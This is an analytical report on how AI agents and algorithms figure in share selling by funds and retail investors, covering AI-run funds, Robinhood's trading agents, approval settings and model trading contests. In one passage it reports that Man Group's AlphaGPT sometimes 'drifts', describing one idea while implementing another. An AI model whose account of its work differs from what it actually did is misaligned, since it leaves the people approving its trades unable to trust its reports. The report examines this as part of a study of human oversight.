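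A trade can be human on one side and automated on the other. When an individual shareholder taps "sell" on her phone, she has chosen the company, the number of shares and the moment. Her broker's software only forwards the order, and European law does not count forwarding as algorithmic trading. According to the SEC's *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021* (2021), the broker may send the order to an exchange, to an alternative trading system (a private venue) or to a market maker that trades off exchanges. If the order goes to a market maker, that firm's program sets the price at which it buys from her, so anyone who counts both sides of the trade will find an algorithm.

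The market makers that specialise in filling such orders are known as retail wholesalers. *Year in Review* (2026), from another American exchange, MEMX, reports that they handled 32% of total volume in 2025, up from 28% in 2024. This is one of the few recent figures for trading with an automated market maker on one side, but it is partial because market makers also trade on exchanges. It is higher than Bloomberg's 21% for retail investors, but the two figures come from different counts and may not cover the same orders, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

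Retail sales are the part of trading volume most likely to reflect human decisions, except when a trading agent makes the sale. But few individuals own enough of a company, or know enough about it, to worry its managers by selling.

### What India's exchange publishes

India offers unusually detailed data, and its National Stock Exchange (NSE) ranks third in the world by number of share trades, according to the exchange's monthly bulletin, *Market Pulse* (2026). Business Standard's *Trading with machine* (2025) reports from NSE data that by the end of February 2025, algorithms accounted for about 54% of the value traded in the exchange's cash market, where investors buy and sell actual shares. People had traded most of the value there until 2023–24. Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* puts the figure at around 40% for BSE, the country's other main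 exchange, and says that the share of algorithmic trading has quadrupled in ten years.

Two brokers told Moneycontrol that they estimate 95% of algorithmic trades come from high-frequency firms and others that keep their computers beside the exchange's. The exchange has not confirmed the figure. If it is roughly right, the rise of algorithms in India has mostly changed who acts as the intermediary between investors, since firms that compete over microseconds rarely hold shares for long.

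Another NSE series could mislead a reader in a similar way. Mampatta (2026) reports that dealer-led systems, through which brokers' staff enter customers' orders, fell from more than 60% of cash-market turnover in the financial year 2014–15 to about 25.1% in 2025–26. The decline took a person out of many trades, but often that person only typed in the order. Customers who now place orders themselves decide as much as they did when they telephoned a dealer.

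Turnover also gives the most weight to the investors who trade most. In May 2026, according to Outlook Money's *Who is really driving Dalal Street* (2026), 2.6% of active investors on the NSE generated nearly 92% of cash-market turnover. A founder's family that sold a tenth of a company after holding it for twenty years would barely register in such figures, although the sale would alarm the managers more than a million quick trades would.

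### Shares that funds hold by rule

Index funds present the opposite problem, because they can own a large part of a company and hardly trade it. Suppose that over a year an index fund holds five million shares and sells 50,000, while a market maker trades 50 million but ends every day with none. Volume statistics would make the fund look a thousand times less important. The fund's holding matters more for exit, though, because the fund won't sell those five million shares in response to bad management.

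TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse April 2026* (2026) reports that funds tracking the Nifty indices of India's NSE held $101.1 billion, while the companies listed on the exchange were worth $4.4 trillion, so these funds held the equivalent of about 2.3% of the market. That is a minimum for rule-following funds, because others track indices from different publishers. By contrast, algorithms did 54% of the trading on the same exchange. India's low share is a poor guide to the United States, where index funds have been sold since the 1970s and own a much larger part of the market.

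When index funds own more of a company, a smaller group of shareholders could sell because of the managers' conduct. If index funds held 30% of the company, only the owners of the other 70% could threaten to sell. Whether they did would depend on what they knew and how they made decisions, and some of them could be funds that sell only according to a model.

### The decisions that nobody counts

To measure machine exit, a researcher would have to exclude market makers' resales and count only sales by investors who had meant to keep the shares. She would also need to know whether a person or a program chose each sale, and whether the reason had anything to do with how the company was run. Exchanges don't collect that information, and brokers usually see only the order. No published figure on either side of the Atlantic, or in India, accounts for all of this.

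European regulators have some of the data needed to measure how many investment decisions machines make, because firms' trade reports identify the person or algorithm behind each one. Counting those entries would be a far better guide than the share of algorithmic volume, but it would not show why anyone sold or how much thought an employee gave to a model's choice before approving it.

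## Finding out who decides to sell inside a fund

The trade reports that European firms send to regulators are not public, so an outsider has to infer who decided on a sale from the type of fund that made it. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual funds vary.

| Kind of fund | Who sets the goal | Who picks the shares | What triggers a sale | Who can stop it | Does the sale reflect on management? |
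|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | The firm that runs the fund, by choosing an index | The index provider, through its rules | Withdrawals or a change in the index | Nobody, as long as the fund follows its index | Rarely, and late |
| Quantitative fund | The firm's staff | A model that the staff designed | A change in the model's scores, limits or cost estimates | Staff, who can overrule the model or switch it off | Only if the model measures something managers affect |
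| Discretionary fund whose manager uses language models | The firm and the manager | The manager | The manager's judgment, or withdrawals | The manager or the firm's risk staff | Often |
| AI-run fund with approval of each trade | The firm's staff | AI agents propose, people approve | An agent's proposal | The person who approves trades | Depends on what the agents look for |
| AI-run fund without approval of each trade | The firm's staff | AI agents | An agent's decision | Staff, by changing the limits or switching the system off | Depends on what the agents look for |

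### Index funds cannot leave

An index fund promises its investors the return of a published index, and a separate company, the index provider, usually writes the index's rules. Most big share indices weight companies by market value. The fund's staff don't need an opinion about any company, and they can't act on one by selling. Suppose a company makes up 2% of the index, and the fund sells its shares because the chief executive is wasting money. If the shares then rise by 20%, the fund falls about 0.4 percentage points behind the index. Investors who chose the fund to match the index would consider that a failure, even if the staff were right about the chief executive.

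A fall in the share price doesn't make the fund sell either. When a share drops from £10 to £7, the company's weight in the index and the value of the fund's holding shrink together. The two still match, so the fund doesn't need to trade.

Withdrawals force a fund to sell shares. If investors take £200 million out of a £10 billion fund, it sells about 2% of every holding, however well or badly each company is run. A change in the index makes the fund sell its whole stake in one company. A retailer that slips from 95th place to 112th by market value might leave an index of the hundred largest companies, and every fund that tracks the index would then sell at about the same time. Bad management may have caused the slide, but by then other investors have already pushed the share price down. The retailer could also drop out because several other companies grew faster. A company whose managers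 halve its value, taking it from 5th place to 20th, stays in the index, and the funds keep their shares.

The firm that runs the fund could switch to an index that leaves out companies with some feature the firm dislikes, such as unequal voting rights. The index rules would then include a judgment about governance, but they would apply to every company with that feature and couldn't respond to one chief executive's bad year. Index funds keep voice because they can still vote their shares, but their mandates rule out exit. That would be true even if clerks placed every order by hand, so computers did not cause the loss of exit.

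### From data to order in a quantitative fund

A quantitative fund can sell its shares in a badly run company, but only if its model measures something that bad management changes. The process starts with data. Researchers judge a model partly by a backtest, a simulation of how it would have traded in the past. Companies sometimes correct their accounts later, and a backtest on the corrected figures would give the model information that no investor had at the time. Amadeo Alentorn, head of systematic equities at Jupiter Asset Management, says in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* that his team has collected data live for 20 years and so knows exactly which figures it would have had on a given day.

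The model turns the data into signals, numbers meant to predict which shares will do better than others. A hypothetical fund might score each company from −2 to +2 on how cheap its shares are, the recent trend in their price, and its financial health. Cheapness counts for 40% of the total and the other two measures for 30% each. The fund sells any company whose total is below 0.2. A supermarket chain starts with +1 for cheapness and 0 for the other two, which gives a total of 0.4. Then its managers borrow heavily to buy a rival. Its financial health score falls to −1, which lowers the total to 0.1, and the fund sells.

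The managers' conduct caused that sale, although nobody at the fund had to notice it. But the total would also have fallen to 0.1 if the accounts had stayed healthy and the price-trend score had dropped to −1 because another large investor needed cash.

Before trading, the fund compares the expected gain with the cost. If it holds £20 million of the shares and the model forecasts that a replacement will do 1% better, switching is worth £200,000. The fund sells if the trades would cost £80,000 but keeps the shares if the trades would cost £250,000, however bad the company's managers are. Alentorn adds that Jupiter estimates such costs from a large private dataset that competitors cannot buy. The portfolio must also stay within limits, such as how much it holds in one industry, and a limit can exclude a company that scores well. An execution algorithm receives the order only after these steps.

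Some signals reflect executives' conduct much more directly than a debt ratio does. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes how his finance students at the University of Texas at Austin use language models to score transcripts of earnings calls, on which executives present results and answer questions. The students look for contradictions between the prepared remarks and the answers, and for a finance chief who sounds as if he knows something is wrong. A quantitative fund that included this score in its model would sell on much the same evidence as a discretionary manager who had listened to the call, and it could cover thousands of companies.

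How long a fund keeps its shares also affects which facts it can profit from. Man Group is a London investment firm that runs both quantitative and discretionary funds. Its chief technology officer, Gary Collier, said in a July 2026 interview that its quantitative strategies typically hold positions for days to weeks or months (The Transcript Desk, *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*). A fund that expects to sell within a month gains little from knowing that an acquisition will go wrong in four years, unless other investors begin to see it before the fund sells. Collier also said that the firm can ultimately explain all its trading decisions, but a complete explanation can be that the price trend weakened, with no mention of the company's management.

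Quantitative firms often stress that people are in charge. In *Quant investing in 2026*, BNP Paribas Asset Management says that people must design and select its models and that AI's role is not to make autonomous investment decisions. This fairly describes a human mandate, but it doesn't mean that a person decides each sale.

### What a stock picker hands over

Discretionary managers use language models mostly for reading. In the same interview, Tushara Fernando, Man Group's head of data and AI, described a portfolio manager who follows 50 companies and cannot read everything published about them. Agents search earnings reports, brokers' research and podcasts while the manager is away from the desk, and pick out what affects the portfolio. One agent transcribed a podcast on which the head of engineering at a large cloud-computing company said that data centres big enough to train AI models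 were becoming harder to find. Fernando pointed out that the portfolio manager would not usually have met the head of engineering.

The manager still decides what the shortage means for a company and whether to sell its shares, but he relies on the information the agent selected. An agent might pass on five items out of five hundred and leave out a report that a company pays its suppliers late. The manager might then keep shares he would otherwise have sold, and nothing would alert him to the omission.

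Surveys suggest that firms use AI for this kind of help more than for choosing investments. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, surveyed 323 institutions for *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) and found that 53% used AI or intended to within a year, mainly to analyse data and process information. Proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, also used it to forecast prices. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports that some firms had introduced AI into portfolio management and algorithmic trading, but uptake across the European Union remained uneven and small firms lagged behind.

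According to Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, a promotional column, the hedge fund firm Balyasny says that about 95% of its investment teams use its AI research platform. A figure this high needs more care, because it comes from a case study by OpenAI, which sells AI models, and doesn't show how many teams ask the platform what to sell rather than just for summaries.

Some firms keep the decision with people because they doubt the models' forecasts. Pictet Asset Management's *Evolving AI model* calls language models ill suited to predicting share returns, and the firm uses them to help write commentaries and code and to gather research material. Sury supports this doubt by citing a paper called "Profit Mirage", which found that trading strategies built on language models did extremely well in backtests, but even the best lost at least half their performance on events after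 the models' training data ended. In the backtests, the models had already learned from their training data what happened to the shares. Sury concludes that the funds using language models well "are not cutting the 'human in the loop'". Several newer funds have cut people out of more of the process than he recommends.

### Where people remain in AI-run funds

Man Group's AlphaGPT automates the research behind a quantitative fund but is not itself a fund. According to Republic World's summary of Man Group's description, one agent generates ideas, another writes the code to test them, and a third checks whether the results are statistically sound and make economic sense. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at the firm's quantitative arm, explains the safeguards in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. The system must state its hypothesis before the backtest and may not reverse a signal after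 seeing the result. Developers then inspect the code line by line. A signal that passes the investment committee's thresholds goes into live trading, where staff compare its performance with the research.

These checks are more specific than a general promise of oversight, but they apply to the rule rather than to each sale. Collier told a conference that human committees vet the ideas, which do not go straight to trading, according to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*. An approved signal can then contribute to many sales that the committee never sees. AlphaGPT therefore takes over part of the design work that defines a quantitative fund, while people keep the right to accept or reject the design.

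Poesis, a California firm with ten employees, gives its people a more direct role in trading. HedgeCo.Net's *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis's AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026) describes the firm's AI Clarity strategy, which invests in 80 to 100 large American companies and aims to hold them for about three years. AI agents do the research, propose trades and help decide the timing. Alex Popa, a founder who used to manage money at Capital Group, and his investment team set the risk limits and approve every trade before execution. The strategy has traded the founders' money since August 2026, and Poesis plans to admit outside investors in early 2027.

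Poesis has also let teams of agents run two strategies with full autonomy for a week, The Insider reports, citing a Bloomberg story. One bought for the long term, like Warren Buffett, and the other traded quickly and tried to offset overall market movements. Both stayed within their mandates, which is some evidence that the agents can follow limits. But AI Clarity expects to hold a share for three years, and a week is less than 1% of that, so the experiment can't show whether the agents judge companies well.

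Bridgewater, an American hedge fund firm, runs by far the largest fund of this kind for which this report has a figure. When the fund opened to clients in July 2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (Basak, 2024) reported that its decisions would be based mainly on machine learning, while people helped with risk management, data and the execution of trades. By the end of September 2026 it managed over $4.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. Bridgewater quotes a magazine's description of how the fund differs from its other strategies: "humans train the machine that determines the rules".

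How much people approve after that is less clear. Sury writes that Bridgewater's system forces portfolio managers to sign off on suggested trades, but he gives no source and doesn't say whether he means this fund. The fund also has less to do with exit than its size suggests, because it is a macro fund, which bets mainly on economies, interest rates and whole markets. Basak reports that Bridgewater tested the system on how tariffs would affect asset prices and how central bank policy would affect bonds. If a fund sells American shares in general because it expects higher interest rates, the sale is not a judgment on any company's managers. The same is true of the system of roughly 50 agents built by the former BlackRock executive Andrew Ang, which divides money among broad classes of assets, according to *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*.

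Abundance, which the Instacart co-founder Apoorva Mehta started in 2025, goes further than any of these. Thousands of its agents look for ideas, research companies, choose shares to bet on or against, decide the size of each bet and execute trades. Mehta said in an interview reprinted in News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots* that some of its stock-picking strategies run on AI alone, though people will have some part in upcoming ones. The firm raised $100 million by selling stakes in itself and mostly trades its own capital. Mehta claimed that its returns had beaten several indices but would not name them, so outsiders can't check the claim.

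Lumenai Investments made an even bolder claim with less evidence. Its press release, *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026), announced a fund with "AI agents serving as decision-makers" and people responsible for governance, risk supervision and strategy. The fund had no operating history yet, so the release is evidence only of what the firm planned to sell. Abundance's account of its own fund also casts doubt on the word "first".

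None of these accounts describes a fund whose selling of shares would worry the head of a large company. Even if AI Clarity grew to $1 billion, spread evenly over 100 companies, its average holding would be $10 million, or 0.02% of a company worth $50 billion. The usual threshold for a blockholder is 5%, and the fund would need $250 billion to own that much of 100 companies that size. AI-run funds could matter sooner at smaller companies, or if many of them sold the same shares at once.

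### How many funds use AI, and how they perform

ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) gives the best official count. According to Mondaq's summary, which has the same title, the regulator searched the investor documents of 44,000 funds in 22 languages over four years and found 145, about 0.3%, that said they used AI in their investment process. Of these, 74 invested mainly in shares. The number peaked in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, when one might have expected the label to spread.

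This count relies on funds describing themselves as users of AI, so it can be too high or too low. A fund it includes might use AI only to sort news, which would make it a discretionary fund in the terms used here. Finadium's *ESMA examines AI reality vs. hype for EU investment funds* notes that few funds appeared to have overhauled their strategies, judging by the firms' disclosures. Other funds may let a model choose their shares without mentioning it. Most of the 145 did not explicitly advertise their use of AI, and none referred to AI tools in their regulatory documents. An earlier ESMA study found AI use in fewer than 0.2% of the EU's standard retail funds, and Investment Officer suggested that concern for their reputations might make firms cautious about promoting their use of AI.

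A broader search gives a much bigger number. Wong (2025), a study of whether funds that use AI sell together when markets are under stress, searched the prospectuses of 87,090 equity funds for words connected with AI and found at least one in 16,529 of them, or 19%. This was only the first step in identifying AI users. Keyword counts mislead because a prospectus may mention AI when the fund merely buys shares in AI companies. And if the funds in ESMA's study are typical, a fund that does use AI may not mention it.

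ESMA also compared returns, according to slides from a conference of the French asset managers' association (AFG, 2026). After costs, the funds that said they used AI did neither significantly better nor significantly worse than comparable actively managed funds, even allowing for size, age and geographical focus. Retail equity funds that used AI charged 0.15 percentage points less on average, but for funds driven by AI the gap was only 0.08 points and could have been due to chance.

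The study covered so few funds that it could have missed a modest advantage or disadvantage. Its result is still relevant to exit, because investors who know enough to put pressure on managers by selling should also earn better returns. ESMA's comparison gives no sign that these funds are better or worse informed about companies than their human-run rivals.

Figures for single funds are weaker evidence. According to an unnamed source quoted by Reuters, Bridgewater's machine-learning fund gained 16.4% in 2026 up to 29 September. Pure Alpha, the firm's flagship fund, gained 18.4% over the first nine months, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 11.5%. The machine-learning fund doesn't mainly pick companies, so its results can't show whether a machine recognises bad management. AI Clarity lost 0.3% in October 2026, when the S&P 500 fell by almost 1%, but this covers only one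 month, and the strategy includes a hedge meant to reduce losses when markets are under stress.

Listed funds sold as AI-powered raise a different problem, because the label can describe several arrangements. In one, a model picks the shares and people supervise it. In another, a model helps to write the rules of an index, which the fund then follows. Four of ESMA's 145 funds were exchange-traded, and two of those tracked an index. Altss' *Intelligent Alpha*, a directory entry for an American seller of AI-powered exchange-traded funds, attributes its portfolios to an "investment engine" called Investor X that uses insights from ongoing research. An investor can't learn from such wording whether a person could stop a sale, or what would cause one. The fund's rules and trading record would be better evidence than its name.

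### What an approval is worth

Firms often answer worries about AI by saying that a person approves what the machine proposes. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, describes how portfolio managers at older investment firms proposed trades, risk teams challenged them and committees approved the allocations, so that anyone could later ask who had approved a trade and why. People can ask the same questions about an AI-run fund, but the value of the answers depends on how much time the approver had and what she knew.

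AI Clarity's approvers probably have enough time to review proposed trades. A portfolio of 80 to 100 companies, each held for three years, replaces about 27 to 33 companies a year. Each replacement requires a sale and a purchase, which makes 53 to 67 trades a year, or little more than one a week. Changes in the size of holdings would add to this, but Popa's team could still study every proposed exit as thoroughly as a traditional fund manager would.

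The same promise would mean much less in a faster fund. A fund that held 1,000 companies for an average of one month would make about 2,000 trades a month, or 95 each trading day. A person who spent eight hours a day approving them would have about five minutes for each. This is one reason quantitative firms approve models instead of trades, and it suggests that Poesis would find it much harder to keep approving trades in a strategy like the quick one it tested for a week.

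A count of refusals would show whether approvers ever disagree with the machine, but the public descriptions of AI Clarity and AlphaGPT don't include one. HedgeCo.Net reports that Poesis's staff approve every trade, but it doesn't give the number of proposals they turn down. Collier thought that 15 or 20 models devised by AI had passed Man Group's full process, but he didn't say how many had failed. A year earlier, Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* had reported several dozen approved signals. A model may combine several signals, so we can't tell from the two figures whether the committee has become stricter.

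Even a published refusal rate would be hard to interpret. If an approver accepts 98 of 100 proposals, the machine may be excellent or she may have stopped reading them. The firm could test this by inserting flawed proposals, such as a sale based on another company's accounts, and counting how many she catches. It could also track the shares that the machine proposed selling but she kept. If they did no better than the shares she agreed to sell, her refusals added nothing to the fund's returns.

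What the approver reads also matters. AlphaGPT logs a reason for each decision, and Fang argues that this gives more visibility than a human researcher often provides. But a language model's written reason can differ from what its code does. Republic World reports that Man Group has seen a version of this problem, which the firm calls drift, in which the system describes one idea and implements a slightly different one. The line-by-line inspection of code is a sensible response. An approver who sees only a written explanation beside a "sell" button would lack that protection.

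Technical limits can at least stop an agent from selling without a person's permission, though they can't make that person pay attention. *Where the AI edge really lies* (2026), by the asset manager Robeco, describes an agent that reads an academic paper, repeats its analysis on the firm's data and drafts a memo. People then decide what to do. Robeco wants its systems to enforce what an agent may do, instead of leaving this to the model's judgment.

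Approval also lets a person block sales but not start them. If the agents look at profits and prices and miss a board that lets its chief executive overpay for one rival after another, they won't propose a sale, and the approver won't be asked about the company. To pose a threat of exit herself, she would have to study companies independently and be free to order a sale, as a discretionary manager does. Few people may have time for that in a firm that hopes to manage billions of dollars with fewer than 100 employees, as people familiar with Poesis's plans told Bloomberg.

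## Agents that trade for individual investors

A fund that trades on an AI agent's proposals still has staff to question them, but an individual who connects an agent to her own brokerage account writes the instruction and checks the trades alone. If she turns the checking off, the agent can sell shares before she knows about it.

In 2026, several American brokers began to offer agents that trade for individual investors. The brokers connect these agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language model use outside services. The best-documented example is Robinhood, an app-based broker with about 29 million customers.

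### From an instruction to a sale

Suppose a customer's agent holds 40 shares in a supermarket chain for her, and she tells it to check every morning and sell if the managers borrow much more. The agent uses one of the broker's tools to look up her holdings and another to fetch the latest price. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the early months of the service, lists ten such tools, none of which covers a company's debts. The agent therefore has to search the news or the company's accounts, if it has access to the web.

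It finds that the chain has borrowed $2 billion to buy a rival. The customer never said how much borrowing was too much, so the model has to decide that too. If it decides that $2 billion is too much, it uses a third tool to simulate the sale and check for warnings, then prepares the order. If she has kept approvals on, the app shows her the order to accept or reject. If she has turned them off, the order goes straight to the broker.

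In this case the customer set the policy, but the model judged whether the facts met it. An instruction to "sell if the price falls below $20" would have left the model nothing to judge, while "sell anything that looks badly run" would have left it almost everything. Robinhood's terms treat all three instructions alike. The help page tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" and warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if they have asked it to. Under that rule the customer bears the losses, even though the model judged the supermarket's managers.

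According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can read the details of all the customer's accounts but can trade only in a separate one that she opens and funds for it. If she holds the supermarket's shares in her main account, an agent that discovers the supermarket has been borrowing recklessly can tell her but cannot sell the shares.

### The approval switch

Robinhood launched the service on 27 May 2026 for customers who already had an agent from another company. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reported that these agents could trade shares without the customer approving each transaction. Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) described the previews as optional for customers.

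On 29 September the company announced its own agents, built into the app, with a new default setting. Robinhood (2026) said that customers would be asked to approve each trade unless they changed the setting, which they could do at any time. More customers should now see each trade before it is made, since people often keep default settings. Robinhood has not published the share of customers who turn approvals off.

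Robinhood plans to add "Loops", standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock, such as an overnight search for opportunities. The feature would give customers a reason to let agents trade without approving each order, because an overnight strategy is of little use if orders have to wait until the customer wakes up.

Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which the company wrote for employees testing an early version of the agent, a scheduled task could run as often as once a minute and place one or more trades each time. Pausing it would stop new instructions but would not cancel orders the broker had already received. The terms for customers may differ, but a task that placed one order a minute through a 6.5-hour trading day would send its owner 390 approval requests, and hardly anyone would read them all.

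Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the broker does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents its customers use. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports the company's view that taking an agent's suggestion is like asking the internet or a friend. He adds that nobody yet knows who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

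### Many accounts, little money

By the end of September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents. That number shows interest in the product but doesn't measure how much customers use it, since a customer can open an account, put $50 in it and leave it unused.

A better figure came a month later, when chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors on 27 October that agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's Chinese-language transcript of the call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Spread over 150,000 accounts, that is about $1,700 each, or less if customers had opened many more accounts by then. Robinhood's monthly figures (2026) put all its customers' assets at $395.9 billion at the end of September, or about $13,800 per customer. Agents therefore managed roughly 0.06% of the money on the platform. If all the agent accounts had invested everything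 in one company worth $5 billion, they would together have owned 5% of it, the usual threshold for a single shareholder to count as a blockholder.

The agents could still account for a larger share of the trading than of the money, because a program can trade the same dollars repeatedly. If they had sold and rebought their entire $250 million on each of October's 22 trading days, they would have traded $11 billion, or 3.4% of the $325 billion of shares that Robinhood's customers traded that month. The actual share was probably far lower.

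In another figure from September, Robinhood reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. These uses can include checking a price, reading a balance or simulating an order, so the figure is not a count of trades, although Roberts describes it as agents "transacting" that often. It comes to about 200 uses a day for each of the 150,000 accounts. An agent that looked up one share price every two minutes during trading hours would reach 195 without buying or selling anything.

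The boldest forecast comes from Neil McDonald, the American chief executive of Moomoo, a rival platform that opened to agents in April. He estimated that agents could execute some 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. McDonald has an interest in promoting the product, and his estimate includes trades that customers choose and agents only execute. Webull, Public, eToro and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, so the number of connected accounts could grow quickly even if the money in them does not.

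### What happened when models traded alone

The start-up Nof1 tested what models do when nobody approves their trades. In its Alpha Arena, eight leading models traded American technology shares in four two-week contests, and each model started each contest with $10,000. Business Standard reports that one contest gave the models a variety of signals, another told them to trade defensively, a third let them see how their rivals were doing, and the fourth involved heavy borrowing to enlarge bets. Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results showed a profit.

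The models also traded at very different rates. In the contest where models could see their rivals' results, xAI's Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and achieved the best result of all. Under the same prompt, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418, or roughly 140 each trading day. Frequent trading is expensive even when the choices are no worse than average. At a cost of 0.05% per $1,000 trade, Grok would have paid $79 and Qwen $709, about 7% of its starting money.

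Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, sees problems beyond the number of trades. He says that the models find information well but misjudge how much weight to give each piece, such as an analyst's rating or an executive's sale of her own shares. He says they also mistime trades and bet the wrong amounts. His view is informed, but his company is building a system for individuals who want to create trading agents, and he argues that models need such a system to have a chance.

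Other contests produced similar results. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them and found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. The first finding could easily happen by chance. If eight models each had an even chance of a profit, independently of one another, at least one would make money in 99.6% of contests. If each had a 6-in-32 chance, the rate in the Alpha Arena results, at least one would still make money in 81% of contests. An advertisement based on the winner's return would therefore not show that the model trades well.

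Two weeks is also far too short to reveal skill. An agent that beat the market by an average of 5% a year would delight most professional investors, but its advantage over two weeks would average about 0.2%. If luck typically moved its yearly result by 20% in either direction relative to the market, which is plausible for a handful of technology shares, luck would typically move the two-week result by about 4%. The advantage grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. The advantage would therefore take 64 years to reach twice the typical effect of luck, and the agent's developers would have replaced the model many times by then.

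Testing a model on old prices can mislead because the model may already know what happened next, as in "Profit Mirage". Live contests avoid that flaw, but Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, notes that the models in them lack the private research and good execution available inside a large hedge fund. He thinks the same agents would do better there. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has found no trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects anyone who builds one to keep quiet about it, so public contests may miss the best bots.

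Large losses are somewhat stronger evidence than small gains, because a third of the money is a lot to lose in two weeks through bad luck alone. But borrowing can magnify an ordinary fall in technology shares, and the 32 results came from the same eight models trading the same kind of shares. The results are reasonable evidence against letting those models trade unsupervised, but weak evidence about later models or about an agent that makes two trades a year.

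Models may do better on a narrower task, such as predicting the direction of earnings estimates. Intelligent Alpha, which sells AI-powered funds, gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of earnings calls and up to ten web searches each. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT predicted the direction correctly 68% of the time. But if, for example, 65% of the estimates moved the same way that quarter, a model that always guessed that direction would have scored almost as well.

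### Whether the agents would all sell at once

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using advanced AI to trade could take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader, also worries that individuals' agents may crowd into the same shares because they search the same public data. In 2007 several quantitative funds suffered heavy losses when they rushed to sell at once. Similar holdings and a shared reason to sell were enough to cause this, without language models.

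In the contests, however, models given identical instructions traded differently. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones, and Qwen took large risks with borrowed money. This suggests that three customers who each used a different one of these models would be unlikely to sell the same share on the same morning.

The Alpha Arena comparison is between different models, but the danger comes mostly from many customers using the same one. Suppose 100,000 agents own a company's shares and each has a 5% chance of selling on a given day. On average, 5,000 sell. The actual number typically differs from that average by N√(p(1 − p)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)), where N is the number of agents, p is each one's chance of selling, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always act together. The typical difference is about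 70 sellers when ρ is 0, and it rises to about 6,900 when ρ is only 0.1.

Differences between models can't eliminate the correlation. If customers were split evenly among four models, and agents using different models were uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.4 among users of the same model would still produce an average of 0.1. An even split is also optimistic. Robinhood offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but customers have a good reason to choose one of OpenAI's cheaper models, which is free to use until the end of 2026.

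The *Journal* also describes an experiment that supports the Bank's argument. In a working paper distributed by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, economists asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios of highly priced companies with the most media coverage, and these portfolios did not appear to outperform funds that track the market. Different models can therefore choose the same shares even if they trade them at different times. This makes the contest results less reassuring, because one piece of bad news could reach many agents that hold the same few shares.

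Differences in customers' instructions should reduce the correlation, but nobody has published a test that measures by how much. A researcher could give thousands of copies of one model the kinds of instructions that real customers write, start them with different holdings, and count how many sell after the same news. She would need to repeat the test with several models and on days when prices are falling sharply.

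For now, the agents have too little money to move the whole market. If all of Robinhood's agents sold everything in one day, the $250 million in sales would equal 1.7% of the value of the shares its customers trade on an average day. Small companies are more exposed, and one of Robinhood's sample instructions asks for a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. If agents held $2.5 million of shares in a company whose stock normally trades at $1 million a day, they could not all sell without pushing the price down. Whether the company's managers should learn anything from the fall would depend on why the agents sold.

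### What makes an agent sell

The instructions that brokers and customers have described mostly concern prices, news and fixed limits. Some would make an agent buy shares rather than exit. The table shows what would happen under each instruction if a company's managers wasted money and its share price fell. The first, second and fourth instructions are slightly shortened versions of Robinhood's examples, and the others are invented.

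| Instruction | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Buy $100 of the shares whenever they fall by 2% or more in a day | Buys more |
| Keep 20% of my money in this company and 80% in that one | Buys more of whichever has fallen behind |
| Sell if the shares fall 10% below what I paid | Sells, but only after other investors have lowered the price |
| Use news, social media and recent prices to make the case for and against the shares | Reports to the customer, and may mention the managers if the news does |
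| Sell if debts grow faster than earnings | Sells once the accounts show it |

The second instruction is ordinary, cautious advice that illustrates the problem. Suppose a customer has $200, or 20% of her portfolio, in a badly run company and $800 in another. The first company's shares lose a quarter of their value, leaving her with $150 in it and $950 altogether. To get back to 20%, the agent buys another $40 of the shares. This rewards the managers with slightly more demand for the shares just when an informed shareholder would be selling.

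The customers who spoke to the *Journal* did not describe agents that judge managers either. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, has one that copies the most promising large, aggressive trades in options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. Angel Gutierrez built one that scores his option contracts to decide when to sell them. Selling an option isn't exit in the sense used here, because its holder need not own any of the company's shares. Colin Edsman has agents that search for promising shares and review his holdings before the market closes, and their search could in principle consider how a company is run.

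In September, Robinhood described nine paid data services for its agents, on subjects such as unusual options trades, social-media chatter, weather and share trades by members of Congress. One includes companies' basic financial figures, and another will provide satellite images. None is aimed at the questions a worried shareholder would ask, such as whether the board overpaid for an acquisition or why the finance chief resigned.

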